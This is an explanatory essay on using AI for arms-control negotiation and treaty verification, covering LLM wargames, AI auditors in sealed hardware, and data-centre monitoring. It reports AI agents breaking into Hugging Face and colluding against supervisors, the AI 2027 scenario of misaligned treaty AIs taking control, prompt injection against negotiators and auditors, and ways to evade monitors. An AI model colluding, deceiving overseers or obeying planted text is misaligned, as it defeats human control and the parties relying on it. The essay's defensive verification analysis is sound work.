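Each side in a negotiation might instead send its own AI agent. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent bargained with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The researchers rated the instructions for warmth (friendliness and interest in the other side's needs) and dominance.

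Warm agents reached more deals, so they earned more overall when there were several issues to trade. But when they did reach a deal, they got less out of it, while dominant agents got more. For two racing countries, failing to agree is far worse than agreeing on mediocre terms. In the payoff example, a race is worth 0.29 and mutual restraint 0.54. A government that judges its AI negotiator only by the terms of the deals it reaches could therefore end up with one that is too aggressive.

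AI negotiators also have weaknesses that diplomats lack. Vaccaro and colleagues found that some entrants in a negotiation competition did well with prompt injection, which means adding text to the conversation so that the other side's model mistakes it for an instruction. An earlier paper, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), found that a model could raise its payoff by 20% against GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate. These models are old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But a state with a skilled intelligence service would try much harder than the competition's entrants.

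Researchers have since made the tests more realistic. *PieArena* (2026) uses negotiation cases from business schools, and *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) puts nine language models into a market with negotiators that follow fixed rules, optimise or learn from data. Both deal with commercial bargaining, in which a party can usually go to court if the other breaks the agreement, whereas two rival states have no such court.

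### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary states, with less encouraging results. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) describes wargames in which most models escalated, often suddenly. Some got into arms races, and a few used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

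Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude did what it had announced when stakes were low, but often went further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear.

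The ladder of actions in Payne's games included eight concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. This is worrying if models are to help with negotiations. However, the games had a winner and a loser, and a concession meant yielding to an enemy, whereas in a treaty each side concedes something in return for something else. The results are therefore more relevant to a model advising one side under pressure, particularly near a deadline, than to a mediator seeking terms that suit both sides.

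*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios about nuclear policy, including 25 in which a state decides whether to cooperate with an agreement that limits nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of every question five times. The Chinese model GLM declined to cooperate in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE, also Chinese, cooperated in 59% and GPT in 56%.

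The models could only choose between cooperating and not cooperating, which may make them look less cooperative than they are. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating with conditions. Much of real arms control is also conditional. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether 72% is high by the standards of professional diplomats.

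Jensen and colleagues' findings on consistency are harder to explain away. When given each arms control prompt five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 65% of the prompts. Every model's answers also varied with the country it was advising, although some of this variation may be reasonable, since countries have different interests. Jensen and colleagues also cite earlier work, based on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia.

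The language of a discussion can affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models received the same history of a crisis in different languages and had to choose the next move. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Two governments that consulted the same model, each in its own language, could therefore get different advice. Before using a model as a mediator, they would need to give it the same draft terms many times, in both languages and with the countries' names swapped, and check whether its proposals changed.

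### Commitments that the other side can read

Even a good agreement will fail if neither side is sure enough that the other will keep it. Checking compliance afterwards can raise that confidence, and AI auditors might help with this. Each side could also let a program decide whether to comply, with rules that the other side can read in advance.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the basic idea in 2004, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Normally both defect. The outcome can change if each player submits a program that reads the other's program before it moves. A program called CliqueBot cooperates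 if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a stable pair of programs a program equilibrium.

CliqueBot is fragile because it defects if the other program's code differs from its own by a single character. A more flexible program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Mathematicians have proved that two copies of this program will both find such a proof and cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first.

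Programs can also simulate each other, but this can create an endless chain in which each simulates the other simulating it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) considers programs that avoid this by having a small chance at every step of acting without simulating anything. If that chance is 5%, the chain ends after 20 steps on average.

In AI development, the programs might control access to each country's largest data centres. Each would block any training run above the agreed limit as long as it could verify that the other was doing the same. In the payoff example, your country could then be well over 84% confident that its rival would keep to the limit, instead of having to guess.

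This would require a great deal of openness. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) assumes that institutions can fully see each other's true operating procedures. The program that a country shows its rival must be the one that actually runs, the government must be unable to replace that program, and the program must control all of the country's large data centres. A country that could prove all this to its rival would already have solved most of the verification problem.

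Partial openness may still be useful. Duclaux and colleagues model a program that receives incomplete information about its opponent, such as the family of AI models it belongs to. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. A state might therefore gain something by disclosing part of its decision procedure, although the experiments used small mathematical games, not negotiations.

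A language model is a poor substitute for a program of this kind, because nobody can read its billions of weights and prove what it will do. But it could write a program that commits its side, or read the other side's program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models can read such code. The researchers asked models whether each of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. Newer models would probably do better, but the code that governs a national data centre would be far longer than these strategies, and whoever wrote it might have hidden something in it.

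Transparency between AI agents can also be dangerous. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about agents that cooperate against the people meant to supervise them. They cite the attack on Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. If two countries' AI negotiators can read each other's code well enough to trust each other, they may also be able to make a deal that serves neither government.

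### The treaty AI in AI 2027

In AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, the United States and China have each built superintelligent AI, and neither trusts the other to keep a treaty. Their AI systems propose to design a joint successor that will serve the agreement. Both countries then replace their own AI with it, one data centre at a time and at the same pace, using new chips that reveal any tampering and run only AI that complies with the treaty. Afterwards, neither country has a separate AI system it could use to break the treaty.

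Under the plan, neither country would need to trust the other's government, because the treaty would no longer depend on what that government wants. Both would instead have to trust the new system, the AI systems that designed it and the factories that made the chips. Each would also have to be sure that the other had kept no hidden copy of its old AI.

The scenario itself shows how this could go wrong. In one of its two endings, both countries' AI systems are secretly misaligned. They give the successor their own goals, and the treaty meant to bring peace puts it in control. In the other ending, the American system is trustworthy, but the Chinese one trades away its own government's interests for a share of the resources of space. The Chinese leaders cannot tell, because they cannot understand the negotiations.

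Program equilibrium uses programs that people can examine and, in simple cases, prove things about, but nobody can yet do the same for an advanced AI system. A government could safely accept a treaty AI only after researchers had learned to check such a system's goals, and the main reason to negotiate restraint is to give them time to learn this.

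## AI auditors that read confidential records and report only a verdict

Suppose two rival states agree to ban new methods of making AI models better at AI research. To check whether a training run complies, an inspector has to read its code, logs and perhaps training data. These are also the records a developer most wants to keep from its competitors.

Companies resist even much milder inspections. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that companies worry about trade secrets and personal data, and that even an outsider who can only query a model may be able to extract training data or train an imitation of it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated for six days in OpenAI's offices. By Goyal and colleagues' account, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could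 not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Inspectors from a rival state could expect even less access than these researchers had.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. One technique the paper suggests for protecting secrets is to have AI systems analyse material that is too sensitive to share. An AI auditor would do this for a treaty, reading the prover's private records and telling the verifier only whether they comply.

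### Fixed tests, human auditors and AI auditors

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compare AI auditors with two alternatives.

One option is a hard-coded test, a program that follows steps written in advance. It could add up the computation in a training run or search the data for any gene sequence on a forbidden list. Both sides can read the program beforehand and see exactly what it will report. But its programmers have to foresee every way of breaking the rule. A program that searches for a banned algorithm by name will miss it if the developer has renamed it.

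Human auditors can follow up on whatever looks odd, and there are precedents for giving them access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). But an inspector who learns why a rival's training run worked so well will still know it after the audit. Baker and colleagues mention limiting how much auditors see, or even physically isolating those who volunteer for it.

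An AI auditor can also design new tests based on what it finds, and its operators can wipe its memory afterwards. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to audit in this way.

The party being audited might give an AI auditor deeper access than it would give any person, because the AI can forget what it saw, and deeper access makes some kinds of cheating easier to catch. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to audit 1,500 simple classifiers. The developer sometimes passed off a classifier's response to one input as its response to another, and the auditing network had to spot the swap. Access to the classifier's internal layers was decisive for this task, but extra data and computing power helped more in measuring whether a classifier treated two groups equally. Frontier models are far more complicated than these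 classifiers, so this is only weak evidence about them.

### How Agentic Witnessing works

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) gives the most detailed design for an AI auditor. Rowstron, who works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder of research, also built a prototype. In the design, a prover holds the records and a verifier wants to know something about them. The auditor is an AI agent that acts as an intermediary and runs in a trusted execution environment. Anyone can inspect the auditor's source code, and the chip's attestation lets both sides confirm that this is the code running.

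The prover first signs a ticket that sets limits for the audit, such as 40 questions and 50 file requests or searches per question. The prover also gives the auditor a list of every file's hash, and the auditor stops the audit if a file no longer matches its hash.

The verifier's own AI agent breaks a broad question, such as "does this code do what the paper describes?", into narrow ones, choosing each based on the previous answer. The auditor can list, search and read the prover's files to answer each question, but it returns only one of four words: true, false, unsure or error. A simple filter blocks any other output, so even a verifier that tricks the auditor into trying to reveal a file receives only one of these words.

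Meanwhile, the auditor and the prover each keep a hash chain, a running fingerprint of everything that has passed between them:

H₀ = hash(file list, ticket)

Hₙ = hash(Hₙ₋₁, latest request, latest reply)

Every hash depends on all the earlier ones, so altering an early reply would change every hash from that point on. Both parties sign the hashes as they go, so neither can later deny what it sent.

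With each answer, the verifier receives a public proof, a signed certificate that ties the question and the verdict to the hash chain. When the audit ends, the auditor also writes a private proof containing the full exchange and its reasoning, encrypted so that only the prover can open it. The verifier keeps a copy of the encrypted proof. If the prover and verifier later go to court, the prover can decrypt it to show how the auditor reached its verdict.

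All this shows that the files stayed the same during the audit, but not that the developer trained its model with them. A developer could show the auditor a clean copy of its code and run something else, so the auditor would also need evidence captured from the chips and networks used for training.

### How much the answers can leak

A dishonest verifier could use its questions to steal information, for example by asking whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then the second, and so on. Rowstron protects against this with the limit on questions.

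An answer chosen from four options carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. A session of 40 questions can produce 4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰ different sequences of answers, so it can reveal at most

40 × 2 = 80 bits

Eighty bits is as much as ten characters of plain text. A thief who learned 80 bits of a 256-bit key would still have to guess the other 176, which is infeasible. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, come to 1.6 trillion bits.

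However, this bound applies only to a single session. Four sessions could reveal 320 bits, more than the whole key, so the parties would also have to cap the total across sessions.

A more serious problem is that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, as Scher points out. A rival that has spent a year wondering whether a training method works at scale needs only one answer to learn that a leading developer uses it. Rowstron suggests that the prover could approve each question before the auditor answers it, but this would also warn a cheating prover of what the verifier suspects.

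The time an answer takes can also reveal confidential information. Rowstron proposes making every answer take the same amount of time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this into the prototype. At 20 minutes each, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

### A test on 21 research codebases

Rowstron tested whether an AI auditor can judge open-ended questions by treating the public code of 21 computer science papers as if it were private. The verifier's agent had the paper, the auditor had access to the code, and the system answered five questions about each paper and its code. As a negative control, he repeated the audits with each paper's code paired with a wrong paper, picked at random from the other 20.

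| Question | Right paper | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results come from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |
| Is the code complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype |
| Is its cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable |

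On the first two questions, the system never mistook a wrong paper for the right one. With the right papers, five of its 42 answers were not the expected "yes", but Rowstron inspected them and concluded that the system seemed to be correct. For example, the published code for ALPS, a scheduling system, lacked the operating-system changes that the paper describes.

A randomly chosen paper is an easy control because it describes an entirely different system. But a developer trying to evade a treaty would present code that looked almost right. Rowstron reports one harder case from an audit of his own project. His draft paper described limits on the number of questions before he had programmed them, and the auditor noticed that the code lacked them.

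The last three questions concern only the code, so the answers should not depend on the paper. Yet 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed between the two runs, including 8 of the 21 about cryptography. Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases and suggests reporting a probability instead of a single word. Still, "is the cryptography correct?" is similar to a question a treaty inspector would ask, and a developer could pass or fail an inspection by chance.

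Rowstron also had Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the code and papers, check the results. It disputed 11 of the 105 answers or the reasons for them, though none on the first two questions. In one case, the system had reported insecure home-made cryptography that the tool could not find. The check was not independent, because the tool could see the system's verdicts and ran on the same underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Rowstron did not verify every finding by hand.

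The audits took between 20 and 85 minutes each. Seven each used more than 40 questions in total, and the longest used 54. Asking all 54 in one session would raise the leakage bound to 108 bits. Better audits will probably need more questions, so a prover that insists on a low question limit gets more privacy but gives its rival less assurance.

### Text planted to mislead the auditor

A developer under audit could try prompt injection, as some entrants in the negotiation competition did, by planting instructions in its files for the AI auditor to return a favourable verdict. Rowstron does not think it feasible to keep such text out, because the auditor has to read the raw files to judge them.

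Rowstron's design makes it harder and riskier for the prover to manipulate the auditor with planted text. The hashes stop the prover from changing files once it sees what the auditor is looking for, so it has to plant the text before the audit. The verifier can ask whether the files contain signs of manipulation. If the prover leaves a file out of its search results and the auditor later reads that file, the auditor can detect the omission and stop. Everything the auditor reads also goes into the signed record, so even a successful attack leaves evidence. Rowstron did not try any such attack on the prototype, so the success rate is unknown.

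Signed evidence may well deter a company that an investor or regulator could take to court. It would deter a state less, because only the prover can decrypt the detailed record and no court can make a great power do so. A treaty could require each side to open disputed records to a neutral panel, but the panel would then see the confidential files that the auditor had read.

Because anyone can inspect the auditor's code, a developer can also cheat by running its own copy and rewriting its files until they pass. Baker and colleagues describe this as a general dilemma in verification, since publishing a method lets both sides test and trust it but also helps the party being checked learn to fool it. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret. In Rowstron's system, the verifier could keep its questions secret until the audit starts, so a developer could rehearse only against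 questions it had guessed.

### Where the auditor's model runs

Rowstron's auditor can use a language model in two ways. It can run a small model, such as one with 8 billion parameters, inside the trusted execution environment, so that nothing it reads leaves that environment. Or it can send what it reads to a larger, more capable model on a company's servers. Rowstron tested only the second option.

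*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) illustrates the drawback with an assistant program that runs in a trusted execution environment but calls Anthropic's Claude for its answers. The environment hides the user's data from the company that owns the machine, but not from Anthropic. Similarly, a Chinese developer audited with Rowstron's prototype would have to send its code to Google. Rowstron measured the accuracy of this less private version of the system, and nobody knows how accurate the more private one would be. His processor also lacked the necessary security features, so he simulated the trusted execution environment and its attestation, which means the test provides evidence about the AI system's judgement but not about the environment's security.

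In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) did run a language model in real sealed hardware, for a simpler purpose. An auditor loads encrypted test questions into a trusted execution environment, and a developer loads an encrypted model. The environment runs the test and publishes the score with an attestation. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that took the test. The scheme measures a model's performance on a fixed test and does not involve reading anyone's records, but it gives an idea of the overhead of sealed computing.

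The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors rented from Amazon. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on a graphics chip without a seal. An auditor would therefore need about nine minutes, rather than five seconds, to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed version, 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics chip. The compressed model also scored lower on a test of general knowledge, with 51.4% against 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Most of the extra cost came from doing without graphics chips. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in sealing could reduce the overhead to about a factor of five. However, Gloria Z notes that frontier models are too large for a single trusted execution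 environment.

The UK AI Security Institute also ran a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. According to Baker and colleagues, the pilot used existing hardware of this kind to run safety evaluations in confidence. It involved an ally's government and a willing company, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work with a prover that wants to cheat.

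Today's hardware would probably fail against such a prover. Baker and colleagues report that, by Intel's count, 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in Intel and AMD products for this kind of computing. A state may also have helped make the chips it holds. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is auditing the hardware, which means checking that a chip contains what its designers claim and nothing else.

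The two sides could instead put the auditor in a small data centre that they guard together. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the prover controls the building's communications and limits what can leave. Each side then relies on its own guards as well as on a chip maker. Apple, Google and WhatsApp also have commercial reasons to want more secure chips because, as Gloria Z points out, they already use trusted execution environments for private AI services.

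### Screening all code for prohibited research

Rowstron's system answers questions about one collection of files. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests a much wider use, which is to help states verify a ban on research that makes frontier models more capable. States might want such a ban because better algorithms would otherwise undermine a limit on compute. Scher lists 28 possible verification methods and considers automated ones, such as AI code review, the best for organisations that inspectors know about.

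Under this proposal, an AI system would screen all code at high-risk organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It could also read experiment logs and research documents. It would report only findings relevant to compliance, for example that a piece of code contains a new training algorithm. Many programmers already use AI tools that review every code change for bugs and security flaws, and Scher thinks some could be adapted to look for treaty violations.

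He names two main difficulties. Outside inspectors would have to verify that the right review takes place every time, since a developer could write prohibited code on a laptop that the reviewer never sees. They would also need assurance that the reviewing AI has the necessary skills, resists manipulation and is not itself trying to sabotage verification.

Scher leaves open which research a treaty would ban, so the rule may be hard for an AI reviewer to apply. If a programmer rewrites a training program so that it runs 3% faster, someone has to decide whether this is maintenance or prohibited research. Rowstron's auditor changed its answer most often on questions that called for this kind of judgement.

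Scher proposes a narrower check for large training runs. Developers would submit the code for any run on a monitored data centre, and an AI system would confirm that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. This check could make secret research less useful. Scher cites Barnett's estimate that about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required no more computing capacity than eight high-end chips. Nobody could find every group of eight chips in the world, but a secret team that discovered a better algorithm with eight chips would still need thousands to train a frontier model with it, and most large data centres would be monitored. The check would not stop a team that also had a large secret data centre.

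### Agreeing on the questions in advance

If AI systems do most AI research, the evidence of a violation may be in conversations with them more than in finished code. Scher therefore also suggests screening what users ask of AI models and what the models produce. An AI company could point to its existing filters, but proving to outsiders that they cover everything would be much harder. Users would also worry that the same filters could be used to spy on them.

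*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a proposal for a 2026 machine learning workshop, addresses this second worry. The monitor and the monitored party both sign a plan that sets out what the monitor may look for. An open-source language model then applies the plan inside a trusted execution environment and evaluates only the queries that the plan allows. Both parties must sign again to change the plan. The proposal's main application is commercial. A company that forbids an AI provider from keeping its data could still let the provider check for dangerous use, and could verify that the provider checks for nothing else.

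Two states could use the same arrangement for code review by signing a plan that lets the classifier check, for example, whether a code change alters the way a model learns, but not what the alteration is. In Rowstron's system, the verifier can ask any question until it reaches its limit, so it can try to extract trade secrets. A signed plan prevents this, but a developer that knows both the questions and the model can prepare its answers thoroughly.

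### False alarms and trust between rivals

Violations are rare compared with ordinary work, so even an accurate AI reviewer will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 code changes in a month, of which 5 break the rules. The reviewer catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent changes:

| Code changes | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 5 | about 5 |
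| Innocent | 9,995 | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 105 |

Fewer than one flag in twenty identifies a real problem, but the flags still save human reviewers a great deal of time. If each change takes two hours to check, reviewing only the flagged changes takes 210 hours, compared with 20,000 for all of them. Scher suggests this division of labour, with automated checks calling in people only when necessary.

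To find five violations, the reviewers have to read roughly 100 innocent changes, any of which may contain a trade secret. A developer might let its own government's inspectors read these changes, but not a rival government's.

A rival would also learn very little from the number of flags. A developer that broke no rules would still get about 100, and chance alone would often move that figure up or down by ten. The auditor can't just report whether it found anything either, because the answer would be yes every month. The reviewer would have to flag only one innocent change in 100,000 to reduce the monthly chance of a false alarm to about 10%.

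A second AI review of the flagged changes could help. If its errors were independent of the first reviewer's and equally rare, only one false alarm would remain, along with four or five real violations. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the two sides would do better to use different models, perhaps one from each country.

The developer could also explain a flagged change to the auditor privately, inside the seal. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should first ask for clarification, then investigate the specific concern, and only later demand a temporary pause or impose penalties. Asking first spares an innocent developer from accusation, but it also shows a guilty one which changes looked suspicious, which helps it disguise the next one. People would have to judge the few cases that remain, and the states could choose reviewers from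 a neutral country who agree to work in isolation.

An imperfect system of this kind could still make an agreement possible. In the earlier example of two racing countries, your country should hold back only if it is more than 84% sure that its rival is doing the same. Suppose it starts out 70% sure, and the whole process, including the human review, clears 95% of honest rivals and 20% of cheats. If the rival is cleared, the probability that it is honest rises to

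(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.92

and holding back becomes the better choice. But if cheats learn to pass 60% of the time, by rehearsing against the auditor or by showing it a clean copy of their code, the figure is only 0.79 and your country should race. The process has to catch about 58% of cheats to make the difference. That is a modest standard for an auditor facing ordinary code, but no one has yet measured how an AI auditor performs against a developer that is trying to deceive it.

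## Chip and data-centre monitoring that AI systems could help to build and run

Because an AI auditor can judge only the records it receives, inspectors also need evidence from the chips and cables that do the work.

Baker and colleagues break verification into two parts. The prover has to show that its declared computing work is what it claims, and that it has no large undeclared uses of compute. Suppose a company declares that it uses the 50,000 chips in its data centre only to answer customers' questions. The verifier has to confirm that the chips ran the model the company named, and that this model passed the tests the agreement requires. It also has to account for the data centre's full capacity, because the company might serve its customers with 40,000 chips and train a new model on the other 10,000. Equipment inside a known data centre cannot reveal a secret one elsewhere, so finding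 undeclared sites is a separate task.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep trustworthy logs of their own activity | States may distrust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
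| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar sensors show whether the declared work adds up to the total | Requires new sensors and trusted computers for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

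The scheme covers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, so it would not apply to small companies and university laboratories. Several layers of monitoring help if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each missed half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, only one in eight violations would get past all three.

The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. AI systems might speed up that engineering.

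### Network taps and hashed records

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a verification system that two rival states could add to existing data centres. Much of the design still needs testing. It assumes a worst case in which the prover's government and companies work together to cheat and the verifier's work together to steal secrets.

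Under these conditions, neither side can trust a chip that the other has made. Researchers have hidden a back door in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Cankaya also points out that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In this design, each side uses its own computers to check the other's. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple physical ones, such as glass fibres that they can examine under a microscope.

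The monitoring starts with network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. The verifier puts one on every cable that connects a group of servers to the outside world. Each tap converts the data to hashes and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover stores the original data.

The prover may suspect that a tap is sending out more than hashes. A splitter, made by fusing two glass fibres together, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, so that the prover can recalculate the hashes and check them. The tap could also hide a message in the brightness or timing of its signal. To prevent this, the prover's equipment converts the light to electricity and back, and sends it on at random times. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier, which can check that the prover has not changed the hashes.

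In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway that would also remove messages hidden in the timing and addressing information of the prover's traffic. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Ordinary network taps are already common. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network. But nobody has yet built the filter against hidden messages as fixed circuitry, which would be harder to hack than software.

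AI systems could help to design such devices and verify them formally, which means proving mathematically that a circuit or program meets its specification. This method works best for small devices. Cankaya cites a prototype, built to check a processor's output before releasing it, whose design took only 3,543 lines of code. An AI system could write the proof and a simple program could check it, so neither state would have to trust the AI system. However, the proof would cover the design and not the manufactured chip, and it would not help if the specification failed to rule out some way of cheating.

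AI systems could also search the monitoring devices for flaws, but this would help states trying to evade monitoring as well as the designers. A state can build a replica of the equipment and have its AI systems attack it in secret until they find a method that works. The designers would need to find and fix the same flaws first.

### Random challenges and recomputation

Once the verifier has the hashes, it can challenge any of them at random, even months later. The prover then has to feed the matching data into a sealed auditing facility inside its own data centre. The facility connects to outside networks only through a few controlled links. It contains at least three small computer clusters, including one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.

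Suppose the challenged data is an answer to a customer's question. Each cluster gives the same question to the declared model and checks that it produces the same answer. Software then checks whether the work complied with the agreement, for instance whether the model was on the approved list. An AI auditor could make the checks that require judgement. All three clusters must agree before any result leaves the facility. If all the checks pass, the verifier might receive only the hashes it asked about.

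If the prover cannot supply data that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the recomputed answer differs from the original, the prover may have lied about which model it ran, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. A mismatch between the clusters blocks the result and starts an investigation. A malicious cluster could send information through deliberate faults, at one bit per fault, so the two sides would also have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

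Recomputation is difficult because AI chips round off numbers as they calculate. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total, which sometimes changes the model's answer. To allow an exact repeat, the prover has to record the type of chip, the model's weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a small model, with software not yet optimised for speed.

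Even an untrusted chip can do the heavy calculation. A simple trusted computer gives the chip the question but not the prover's answer, then compares the two answers itself. A compromised chip cannot fake a match if it doesn't know the prover's answer.

Because the prover keeps the records, the verifier can also re-examine them later with better software. AI auditors may therefore find violations that earlier ones missed, so a developer that wants to disguise forbidden work must fool both today's auditors and those of the next few years. This is one of the stronger reasons to combine hashed records with AI labour.

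### How many checks are enough

Checking every computation would be far too expensive, but random checks can be surprisingly effective. If a fraction f of the work breaks the rules, one random check misses it with probability 1 − f. For n independent checks, the chance of detecting at least one violation is

detection chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the work is undeclared, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Cankaya's figures for other numbers of checks are similar in kind:

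| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of work breaks the rules | If 0.1% does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |

The result does not depend on the size of the data centre, and checks can be repeated. A prover that cheats on 1% of its work has a 5% chance of escaping 300 checks today, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of escaping both those and another 300 tomorrow. In Cankaya's view, this is enough to deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, provided that the chance of detection multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught exceeds what it expects to gain.

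How much cheating matters depends on what the prover could do with the chips it misuses. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A prover that misused 1% of a 200,000-chip fleet would have 2,000 chips, which would need about 20 years for a training run of that size at the same efficiency, though better algorithms would shorten this. Small experiments are much harder to catch. An experiment on eight chips would use 0.004% of the fleet, and 300 random checks would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Random checks are therefore much better for detecting a secret training run than for enforcing a ban on algorithmic research.

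The formula also assumes that every check on a violation finds it. If an AI auditor recognises only half of the violations it examines, 300 checks have about a 78% chance of detecting cheating on 1% of the work, and the verifier needs 600 checks to get back to 95%. Checks can also raise false alarms. If one accurate record in 1,000 fails to reproduce, 300 checks a day will raise at least one false alarm on 26% of days. The agreement could collapse if the two sides can't tell software bugs from violations.

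A formula also cannot settle how much undetected cheating a government should accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how, in the test ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

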